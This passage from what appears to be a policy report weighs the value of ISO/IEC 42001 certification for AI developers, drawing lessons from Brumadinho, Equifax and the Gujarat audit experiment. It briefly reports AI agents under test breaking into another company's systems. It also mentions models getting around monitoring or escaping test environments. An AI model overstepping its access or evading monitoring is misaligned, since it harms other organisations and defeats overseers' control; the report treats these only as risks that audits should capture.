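Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, which is the strength resisting a slide divided by the forces driving it. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of failure. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which water can't escape from the waste quickly enough and the waste may suddenly behave like a liquid. It accepted that result because published research suggested that anything above 1.05 covered possible error in the calculation method.

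The table compares this result with three possible thresholds. The last column gives the loss of strength that would reduce a dam's safety factor from the listed value to 1.0 (1 − 1/factor).

| Safety factor | Where the figure comes from | Loss of strength that leads to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Threshold in TÜV SÜD's audit | About 5% |
| 1.09 | TÜV SÜD's result for the dam | About 8% |
| 1.3 | Advice to Vale from a panel of experts it had convened | About 23% |
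| 1.5 | Canadian Dam Association guideline, cited by Emerman | About 33% |

Neither of the higher figures was binding. The Canadian guideline came from a professional association in another country, and engineers often accept less than 1.5 for undrained conditions. The 1.3 figure had a more local source, but it was advice, and the Brazilian standard at the time left the minimum for undrained conditions to the engineer's judgement. Brazil's mining regulator made 1.3 compulsory only after the collapse. Vale said that the safety factor followed good practice worldwide and was above the reference value in the Brazilian standard. Vale may have meant the factor for drained conditions, for which the standard did give a number.

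Emerman's main objection to the 1.05 threshold is that such a small margin may well cover errors in the arithmetic, but not the larger uncertainty about the waste itself. TÜV SÜD had used average values for the waste's strength, so some of it was presumably weaker. If the true strength was 10% below the estimate, the safety factor was 0.98 instead of 1.09. The instruments in the audit were too poor to rule out an error of that size.

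In Emerman's reading, TÜV SÜD claimed only that the safety factor was above 1, not that the dam met generally recognised safety guidelines. But news articles reported that the company had certified the dam as "safe". Someone living below the dam who heard only that an international company had declared it stable would not have known that the margin was 9%.

#### Whether TÜV SÜD was deceived

The case involves alleged deception as well as a lax threshold. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards (SEC, 2022). In its complaint, the SEC accused the company of knowingly using unreliable laboratory data, hiding important information from auditors and removing those who threatened to withhold a declaration. The case ended in March 2023 with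 payments of $55.9 million, according to NYU Law's *SEC v. Vale S.A*, and the allegations were never tested at trial.

If they are right, TÜV SÜD was working with some bad information. But TÜV SÜD had itself recorded many of the faults in the data, and it calculated the safety factor of 1.09 and chose to accept it. In a response to questions about human rights, the company says that its declaration described the dam's condition when it sent the document to Vale, and that a very comprehensive report accompanied it. That is a fair defence towards Vale, which had the full report, but a weaker one towards the people below the dam, who did not have it.

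#### The state of the proceedings

Nearly eight years after the collapse, no court has decided whether TÜV SÜD is responsible. More than 1,500 claimants are seeking over €600 million from the German parent company in a civil case in Munich, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. They argue that, without a declaration, the authorities would have evacuated nearby communities and workers would have stayed out of the mine. TÜV SÜD says the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time.

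The Munich court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026, with two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer as witnesses. The court wants to know what data the German engineer had and whether he could have used them to judge the dam's stability. According to KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026), the main legal question is whether the parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil, and the technical reports the court had ordered were still missing in late November.

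Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They haven't decided whether to bring charges, and the time limit expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported the criminal complaint.

In Brazil, hearings in the criminal case began in February 2026 and will run until May 2027. The judge may then send the case to a jury. Agência Brasil (2026) counted 15 defendants in January, 11 from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD. It reports that in April the Superior Court of Justice reinstated the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence. That brought the total to 16, according to *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*.

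#### What a binding limit would have changed

If a minimum of 1.3 had been compulsory, TÜV SÜD could not have declared the dam stable on a result of 1.09. This is the best evidence in the three cases that it matters who sets the threshold. At Brumadinho, however, the assessor set it, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the client does. An outside assessor who is free to choose may also settle on a low figure, especially if the client can replace the assessor.

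Refusing the declaration would have saved lives only if it had led somebody to stop the work or move people away, as the claimants say it would have. It would not have made the dam stronger. Brazil's Federal Police concluded in 2021 that drilling into the dam had caused the lowest layer of waste to liquefy, and this could have happened with or without a declaration.

A strict limit would also have put more pressure on the engineers to raise their estimate of the waste's strength. To get from 1.09 to 1.3, they would have needed to assume that the waste was about 19% stronger (1.3/1.09 ≈ 1.19). The measurements were so unreliable that a determined client might have found somebody willing to assume this.

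### Equifax

#### Who certified what

In 2017 hackers broke into Equifax through a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. The site ran on Apache Struts, a widely used software framework, and Equifax had failed to patch a flaw in it. Most of the people whose data the hackers took had never chosen to do business with Equifax, which collects information from banks and other lenders.

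Equifax's information security was certified by EY CertifyPoint, a subsidiary of its financial auditor, Ernst & Young. BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, raised this relationship as a possible conflict of interest in *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*. Customers had demanded the certification, so they were presumably relying on it. It was suspended after the breach.

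The relevant standard was ISO/IEC 27001, which leaves the scope to the client, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

#### Was the breached website covered?

It is not clear whether the dispute website was within the certificate's scope, and the answer affects who was at fault. If the website was outside the scope, EY CertifyPoint had no duty to examine it, and the certificate may have been accurate. Customers who took the certificate to cover all of Equifax would then have misread it.

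If the website was in the audit's scope, the auditors may have missed the flaw because of when they visited. The flaw became public in March 2017 and the hackers were in by May, so an annual audit could easily have fallen outside those two months. But Equifax's patching problems predated this flaw. The UK's financial regulator found that Equifax's British subsidiary knew of serious patching problems at the parent company before the breach and did nothing about them (FCA (2023)). An auditor who sampled patch records might have noticed the same pattern.

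Equifax's former chief executive told Congress in October 2017 that company policy required staff to apply such a patch within 48 hours. They had more than two months to do it. A certification audit is supposed to detect this kind of gap between a rule and what staff do, if the auditors look at the right system.

#### How outsiders could misread the scope

Boundaries between companies make a scope even harder to interpret. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Equifax Canada's security infrastructure was highly integrated with its American parent's, and that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law on every issue it examined, including safeguards. Equifax's British subsidiary had outsourced the processing of British consumers' data to the parent. Even a genuine certificate for either subsidiary could have given its customers little information about the systems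 that held their data, unless the auditors had also looked at how the subsidiary supervised its parent.

Equifax's own publicity shows how a certificate's scope can be left unclear. Equifax's *The Work Number Security Overview Brochure* (2021), which promotes a service for verifying people's employment and income, includes "ISO 27001-global certification" in a list of security credentials. "Global" suggests that the certification covers the whole group. Equifax's *ISO Certification*, a notice on the company's Indian website, names a single subsidiary, Equifax Credit Information Services, as the holder of a certificate. Neither document establishes what the 2017 certificate covered, but the Indian notice gives customers a specific company to ask about.

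### Which failures would strict criteria have prevented?

The three cases involve different kinds of failure, although Brumadinho may also involve deception.

| Case | Main failure | Who set the criterion that mattered | Would strict criteria set by others have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Deception that the audit was not built to find | EU law, with details in PIP's approved documents | No |
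| Brumadinho | An acceptance threshold open to argument | TÜV SÜD, where Brazilian rules left it room | Possibly, if a refusal had led to an evacuation |
| Equifax | A scope that outsiders could misread, and a patching rule that staff didn't follow | Equifax | Probably not |

PIP is the clearest case in which more outside criteria would not have helped, because the company already had strict criteria set by others and lied about meeting them. More criteria also wouldn't help with an AI developer that shows auditors one set of safety tests and uses another to decide whether to release a model. An auditor is unlikely to catch this by comparing documents, and would do better to visit unannounced, look at records the developer didn't select and run some tests independently.

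The answer for Equifax is "probably not" because a regulator could have imposed the same 48-hour rule, and the website would still have gone unpatched if nobody checked. Outside rules on scope might have helped more. If customers had insisted that the certificate cover every system holding consumer data, EY CertifyPoint would at least have had to include the dispute website among the systems it could sample.

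Developer A, with its limit of 1 in 100 a year, most resembles Brumadinho. Its auditor can see the estimate and the limit, nobody needs to be deceived, and the dispute is about whether the margin is good enough. An outside limit would make the biggest difference in this case. But if the law imposed Developer B's limit on both developers, each would have to cut its estimated risk a thousandfold. They could add safeguards or make more optimistic assumptions, and the second is much cheaper. Whoever sets a strict limit therefore also needs someone independent, with access to the underlying evidence, to check the estimate.

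## Do certified organisations cause less harm, and does it matter who pays the auditor?

On average, certified organisations seem to cause somewhat less harm than similar uncertified ones. The best evidence concerns workplace injuries in North America, where certification probably accounts for some of the difference. Who pays the auditor also seems to matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors of polluting factories became far more honest when researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and checked. All of this evidence concerns harms that happen often enough to count, and none of it concerns AI.

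### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was an occupational health and safety standard that later became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required certain procedures but left the level of safety to the organisation. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tested whether certified workplaces were nevertheless safer. The study combined records from large certification bodies with US government injury data for 1995 to 2016. According to a podcast, *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, ten certification bodies supplied records of just over 1,300 US certifications. The injury data came from a compulsory survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the study could use only certified workplaces that the survey had also covered.

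Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Their record improved further after certification. Viswanathan and colleagues paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how the two changed over several years, as Toffel explains in BSI's *Prioritizing people*. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

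An invented example helps separate the two effects. Suppose uncertified workplaces have a constant 10 injuries a year per 100 workers, while workplaces that seek certification start at 8 and fall to 6.4 once certified. The gap between the groups is then 3.6 injuries, but a gap of 2 existed before certification. The other 1.6 is the reduction attributable to certification, or 20% of the original 8.

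Even that may overstate the effect of certification. A company that decides to get certified may also hire a safety director or replace its oldest machines in the same year. The matched comparison accounts for differences that existed before certification, but it can't easily separate the effect of certification from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

Researchers have used much the same method on Canada's Certificate of Recognition, which certifies safety management systems but isn't based on an ISO certificate. McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program*, matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified firms, using data for 2000 to 2015. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, matched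 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones for 2009 to 2020. The table shows the change in certified firms' injury rates relative to the change in similar uncertified firms.

| Province | Kind of injury | Relative change after certification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | Lost-time (the worker misses work) | 14% lower | 12% to 17% lower |
| Alberta | Disabling | 3% lower | 0% to 6% lower |
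| Ontario | Lost-time | 28% lower | 16% to 37% lower |
| Ontario | High-impact | 20% lower | 3% to 34% lower |
| Ontario | No lost time | No change | 8% lower to 8% higher |

The benefit is much larger for lost-time injuries than for some other outcomes. Certified firms may be giving light duties to injured workers who would otherwise have stayed at home, which would reduce the number of injuries counted as lost-time without reducing the number of people hurt. The American results are harder to explain this way, because cases with job transfers or restricted duties also fell.

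The benefit also varies with the kind of firm. Macpherson and McLeod found no benefit in Ontario outside construction, and they warn that even the construction result may reflect selection they couldn't measure. In Alberta, the scheme's ordinary version worked better than the one for small employers. Ontario has since launched another voluntary programme. In *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months and found only "some evidence" of an effect on lost-time injuries. The effect was clearer when they excluded COVID-19 claims.

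*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared matched certified and uncertified workplaces in a 2021 South Korean survey. The certified workplaces had internal arrangements more favourable to safety, but their injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. Joo and Baek suggest that this is partly because certification doesn't require safety results. However, a survey at a single point in time can hide a real effect. If the workplaces that sought certification had unusually dangerous work, certification could have reduced their injuries to the average, and the comparison would show no difference.

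The American study is the best reason not to dismiss certificates that let the client choose its own level of safety. OHSAS 18001 did that, and injuries still fell. But employers already had good reasons to want fewer injuries, such as legal duties, insurance costs and the difficulty of replacing skilled workers. A management system can help an organisation do what it already wants to do, though it is less clear that it would help much where the organisation gains from the risk and outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

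### What a buyer needs to know, and what a regulator needs to know

A buyer choosing a supplier may not care whether certification makes workplaces safer or safer workplaces seek certification. In the invented example, the certified supplier has 6.4 injuries per 100 workers and the uncertified one has 10, so a buyer who wants the safer supplier should choose the certified one. Much the same reasoning applies to an insurer setting a premium.

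Making certification compulsory would mostly affect workplaces that hadn't sought it. If certification reduces injuries by 20%, those workplaces would go from 10 injuries to 8, the same level as the volunteers before they were certified. The result could well be worse, since a manager who wants only the certificate may put less effort into the system behind it. If selection explained the whole gap between certified and uncertified workplaces, the rule would add many audits without reducing injuries.

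Compulsory certification would also make the certificate less useful to buyers, because careful and careless suppliers would both have one. Something similar can happen without a law if every large customer demands the certificate.

An official deciding whether to require ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from AI developers therefore needs evidence that certification itself reduces harm. A bank choosing between two chatbots could make do with evidence that safer developers are more likely to get certified, but so far it has neither kind of evidence. Members of the public exposed to a catastrophic risk aren't choosing a supplier, and knowing that certified developers are safer on average helps them little if the danger comes from one of those developers.

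### Pollution and data breaches

Certified factories also seem to do better on pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than the others. The result is more surprising because the standard's monitoring and sanctions are weak, which is what "weak swords" refers to.

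In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. They compare the standard to a club whose members share a good reputation. An ISO 14001 policy must include a commitment to obey the law, so some of the benefit may come from helping facilities keep to limits that a government has set. ISO/IEC 42001 can't provide that kind of benefit for AI where no such limit exists.

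Later work suggests that the benefits are uneven. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, examined toxic releases from US makers of transportation equipment. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that certification reduced on-site releases only among the top 10% of sites by amount released. It didn't reduce off-site releases, meaning waste that a factory sends elsewhere. A certificate might therefore be a sign of real improvement at a very dirty factory but of little change at a fairly clean one.

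ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard to which Equifax was certified, would be the closest comparison for AI, but there seems to be no study of its effect on data breaches as good as the studies on injuries. Companies often invest in security after an attack, so simply comparing certified and uncertified companies can make certification appear to cause breaches. Counting the certified companies in a list of famous breaches doesn't help either, because the list leaves out every company that avoided a breach.

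*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined how share prices reacted to 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications and 145 certificates under Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that requires a short list of basic protections. Prices tended to rise after a Cyber Essentials award. This shows that investors expected the certificate to be good for business, perhaps by winning contracts, but it doesn't show whether the company became harder to hack.

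### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The written rules allow the regulator to disqualify auditors who file false reports, and they bar an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

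But the factories chose and paid their auditors, as certification clients do. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for this kind of audit. Roughly half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes over two years:

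1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

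#### What auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the engineers found 59% above it.

The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. 73% were between 75% and 100% of the permitted amount, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking implausibly low.

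Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement probably didn't come from the new system attracting more honest firms.

#### What factories emitted

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to about 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

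The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories had cut their pollution, but many of them presumably remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that factories cut pollution where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

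#### Which change made the difference?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show that payment alone made auditors honest. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher readings when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes support one another. An auditor whom nobody checks could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and an auditor who depends on the factory for next year's work has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally checks.

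The experiment is still the best evidence that an auditor's incentives affect how much harm the audited organisation does. A tentative estimate puts the costs of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

Certification bodies may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, because they have to follow impartiality rules and stay accredited, and binding rules on audit time make it harder to win clients by skipping work. But the client still chooses and pays the certification body. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. They believed this conflict of interest exists in all of those markets, but cautioned that their results may not apply to other sectors.

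### What if the factories had set their own limits?

The researchers could identify false reports of compliance because the law set a pollution limit and the engineers could measure the pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such limit for AI risk.

A factory whose smoke contains 240 milligrams of particles per cubic metre can pass an audit against a legal limit of 150 only if its auditor lies. If the factory could set its own limit, it might choose 300, and it would then pass even though the auditor truthfully reported 240. Every audit report in Gujarat could become honest in this way without changing how auditors were paid or making the air any cleaner.

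Developer A, which accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 1 in 100, is like the factory with a limit of 300. It estimates its risk at 1 in 1,000, so it can pass without anyone lying. Assigning its auditors at random and paying them from a central fund wouldn't change the result.

The Gujarat reforms would be more useful with Developer B, whose limit is 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose its managers want to release a system with an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, so they produce a new estimate of 1 in 2,000,000 based on flimsy assumptions. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has more reason to accept the new figure than one assigned and paid by somebody else. But Developer B, unlike Gujarat's factories, can also loosen its limit. Independent payment therefore protects an honest estimate only as long as the client leaves its limit unchanged.

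Repeat checks could also work for some parts of an AI audit. A second certification body could visit a random 20% of certified developers, draw its own sample of records and compare its findings with the first body's. If a developer's estimate relied on a test of whether its model helps people make weapons, an outside team could rerun the test. Neither check needs a risk limit set by someone outside the developer. But while the engineers in Gujarat could measure the pollution itself, nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so a second team could only produce another estimate, with no measurement to show which was closer.

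The reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. In Gujarat they went to a regulator that could close factories, whereas normally only the certification body and the client see an ISO/IEC 42001 audit report. More honest auditors would have some value because they would make the certificate harder to get, but a developer that failed could usually keep operating without one.

### Honest audits of the wrong things

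An honest auditor can still miss the danger. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) argue that audits reassure people rather than fix serious safety problems. Other safety researchers have complained for years about audits that check paperwork for its own sake, and about managers who focus on the audit score because their bonuses depend on it.

An auditor can prove in a minute that a training record lacks a signature, and the company can correct it the same afternoon. To find that a relief valve is too small for the pressure it may have to handle, the auditor needs an engineer's knowledge, access to the calculations and enough time to check them. An audit team with a few days and a long list of requirements will tend to produce findings like the missing signature. The company can then correct all of them and feel safer even though the valve is still too small.

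Finding the physical fault isn't always enough. At Brumadinho, the auditors recorded many faults in the dam and still declared it stable.

Audits can still contain useful information about safety. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that injury rates differed between certified Canadian firms with lower and higher audit scores. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows no score, so readers can't tell a developer that barely passed from one that passed easily.

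### Why a good injury record can mislead

On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident. That evening gas escaped from the Macondo well below the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and causing one of the largest oil spills in history.

The injury record was real, and the crew had probably earned it by being careful about falls, dropped tools and heavy lifting. But the explosion had other causes. Earlier that day, the crew ran a pressure test to check whether the well was sealed. The readings indicated that it wasn't, but the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation and went ahead. Seven years of care around everyday physical hazards need not make someone better at interpreting a pressure test.

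The Canadian results show that certification can reduce one kind of injury a good deal and another hardly at all, so there is little reason to assume that its effect on lost-time injuries carries over to explosions. An old idea in safety management is that minor injuries and major accidents have the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other. This is partly true, since a company where workers report problems and managers fix them will probably have fewer accidents of both kinds. A bad injury record is certainly no sign that a company is safe in other ways.

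Disasters are also too rare for researchers to study in the way they have studied injuries. A company that has 50 injuries a year can see within a few years whether a new procedure is working. If it expects one explosion in a thousand years, it can learn almost nothing from its own record, and even a study of every certified site in a country might include only one or two explosions.

Studies of certified AI developers will probably have the same problem. Privacy complaints, biased decisions and wrong answers are common enough to count, and researchers may find that certified developers have, say, 20% fewer of them. That finding would be useful to a bank buying a chatbot, but it would be weak evidence about the risk of engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. Preventing those depends on different safeguards, which a developer could neglect while keeping its customers happy.

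Researchers could get closer by counting warning signs of the disaster itself. An oil company can record gas leaks and failed pressure tests as well as minor injuries, and the leaks and failed tests happen often enough to compare from year to year. An AI developer could count the times a model got around its monitoring, or a tester broke through a safeguard against weapons misuse. A fall in this count would be better evidence than a fall in complaints, provided the developer didn't achieve it by testing less.

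## What do AI developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover?

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates of the large AI developers mainly cover products that customers can buy. The companies' public descriptions contain little about how they train models and don't make clear whether a certificate covers unreleased models or the environments where researchers test them. This became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

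### Who holds a certificate

AWS announced the earliest of these certificates in November 2024 (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*), and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2025 (Bell, 2025) and another for its cloud business in July (Microsoft, 2025). Neither Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* nor OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives a date or names a certification body, but StackPosture, a website that tracks companies' compliance claims, had recorded OpenAI's certification by 10 June 2026.

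| Company | Announced | Certification body | Accreditation body | Scope as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Schellman | ANAB | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | Schellman | ANAB | "Our AI management system", with no products named |
| Microsoft | 25 March 2025 | Mastermind | IAS | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
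| Microsoft | 17 July 2025 | Mastermind | IAS | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |
| Google | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Consumer and business AI products and models", as AI producer and AI provider |

These descriptions are shorter than the scope on a certificate, and some companies make the certificate easier to find than others. Anthropic put its certificate on its Trust Center, a website for compliance documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certification but gives no scope. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the certificate lists the services in scope, and customers can get it through their AWS accounts. Google refers readers to the public database IAF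 CertSearch. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* directs readers to both the certificate and the audit report.

OpenAI is the hardest to check. Its *Trust Portal* lets the public view its information security certificate and lists three related standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products fall under which standards, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001 either.

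Microsoft has added products to its certification since 2025. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* reports eight, including GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code.

Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers don't appear in CEPA's list of certified companies. The security consultancy Bright Defense doesn't mention certificates for them either in *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026). These omissions are weak evidence that the developers are uncertified, because Bright Defense also leaves out Google and Microsoft, which have certificates. A certificate may name only one company in a group, so a thorough search would include subsidiaries.

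### How many certificates exist, and who was first

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Bright Defense looked for a verified adoption figure in official sources and major news outlets in September 2026 and found none. It reports that the consultancy BCG claimed in January 2026 to be among the first 100 organisations certified. This claim is self-reported, and BCG may have been certified much earlier. If it was certified shortly before the announcement, at most about 100 organisations held certificates two years after ISO published the standard.

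Counting the products that companies advertise as certified would overstate the number of certificates, because one certificate can cover several products. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* describes three Microsoft products under a single certified management system.

At least three accreditation bodies have approved certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB accredited Schellman, IAS accredited Mastermind, and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2026. BSI was the first certifier accredited under the UKAS scheme but not the first in the world, since AWS had announced an accredited certificate 14 months earlier.

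Several other organisations claim to have been early:

- Schellman advertises itself as the first certification body that ANAB accredited for the standard (Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* carries the banner).
- AWS claims to be the first major cloud provider to *announce* accredited certification.
- Anthropic claims to be one of the first frontier AI labs, meaning developers of the most capable models.

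These claims can all be true because each concerns a different group. AWS's claim would hold even if a rival had been certified earlier without announcing it. Anthropic's claim is hard to check against OpenAI and Google, which give no certification dates.

Early certification also had a disadvantage, because auditors did not yet have to meet the minimum experience requirements for auditing AI management in ISO/IEC 42006. ISO published that standard in July 2025, after AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed their initial audits.

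### Who draws the boundary

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to determine the boundaries of its AI management system, considering its own circumstances and the relevant demands of interested parties. It must document this scope but doesn't have to publish it. Manimbo and Sigman, auditors at Schellman, describe the firm's practice in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026). The client first identifies its role as a user, provider or producer (developer) of AI. It then defines the products, services or processes it wants to certify, and the certified scope names the AI systems and components.

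Suppose that Developer A could choose between these two scopes:

> The AI management system supporting the chatbot that Developer A sells to business customers.

> The AI management system covering the training, testing, internal use and release of all Developer A's models.

Under the narrower scope, Developer A might not need any risk criteria for a catastrophe caused by a research model. The audit would not cover the model or Developer A's limit of 1 in 100 a year. It would also cost less, because audit time depends partly on how many people work on AI within the scope.

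A certification body doesn't have to accept the scope a client proposes. In the case of the company that makes cars and trains, European Accreditation's committee expected a management system to reflect the company's core activities. Training models is a core activity for OpenAI or Anthropic, so a certification body could object to a scope that excludes it. But the committee's answer was informal and concerned a different standard, and a client could reply that its core activity is selling access to models.

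Readers can learn a lot from a detailed scope. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, lists the kinds of product covered, the outside suppliers of language models, the cloud services that host the products, the teams involved, and the company's roles as AI provider and AI user. Automation Anywhere's use of other companies' models is therefore in scope, but there is no reason to think the auditors examined how those companies trained them.

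### Training, unreleased models and research

OpenAI's published wording is the broadest of the five. It covers "models" as well as products, and OpenAI describes itself as an AI producer, so the scope probably includes at least some of the work of training the models it sells. Anthropic's announcement mentions policies for how it designs, develops and deploys AI systems, which also suggests that training is included. But Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and sends readers interested in consumer products elsewhere. That may be only because the article is for business customers, so it doesn't establish that the scope excludes consumer products.

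Google names products but not the teams that train the Gemini models, so its description could cover the whole development process or only the running of the finished services. AWS's description is ambiguous in the same way.

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft 365 Copilot uses GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude as an option. OpenAI and Anthropic trained those models, so Microsoft's certificate can't show that they were trained responsibly. It can cover how Microsoft chooses and supervises its suppliers, who must pass security and privacy reviews before Microsoft uses their models. A bank that buys Copilot may find that both Microsoft and OpenAI hold certificates, but it shouldn't assume that the two together cover everything from training to use.

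None of the five companies' descriptions mentions the internal use of unreleased models. OpenAI lists its roles as producer and provider, but not "user", a role that Automation Anywhere's certificate includes. An engineer who writes code with an unreleased model is using AI, so on a strict reading this could fall outside OpenAI's scope. On a looser reading, "models" covers every model OpenAI has, however staff use it.

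The descriptions don't mention research and evaluation environments either. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on testing AI systems, so an auditor who examined a certified product would probably ask how the company tested it before release. But an experiment on a prototype the company never plans to sell may not belong to any product. A dangerous model can cause harm before it has any customers if somebody steals it or it gets out of its test environment.

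### What the companies say their certificates show

A-LIGN's certificate for Automation Anywhere states that Automation Anywhere has a management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, within the stated scope. It adds that this "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

Some AI developers are less careful. Google Cloud describes its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app as "certified", and Microsoft, in its July 2025 announcement, describes its products as "validated by an independent third party". Readers could easily conclude that somebody had tested the Gemini app or Security Copilot, but the auditors examined how each company manages its AI work. Both companies explain that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, but calling the products certified is hard to reconcile with the rules against misleading use of certificates.

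AWS describes its certification more modestly, saying that an independent third party has validated that the company is "taking proactive steps" to manage AI risks and opportunities. It also warns customers that using a certified service doesn't make them certified.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the certificate independently validates its "comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It lists rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has a process for such testing and follows it, but this does not confirm that Claude behaves as intended. Anthropic also hopes the certificate will reassure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety".

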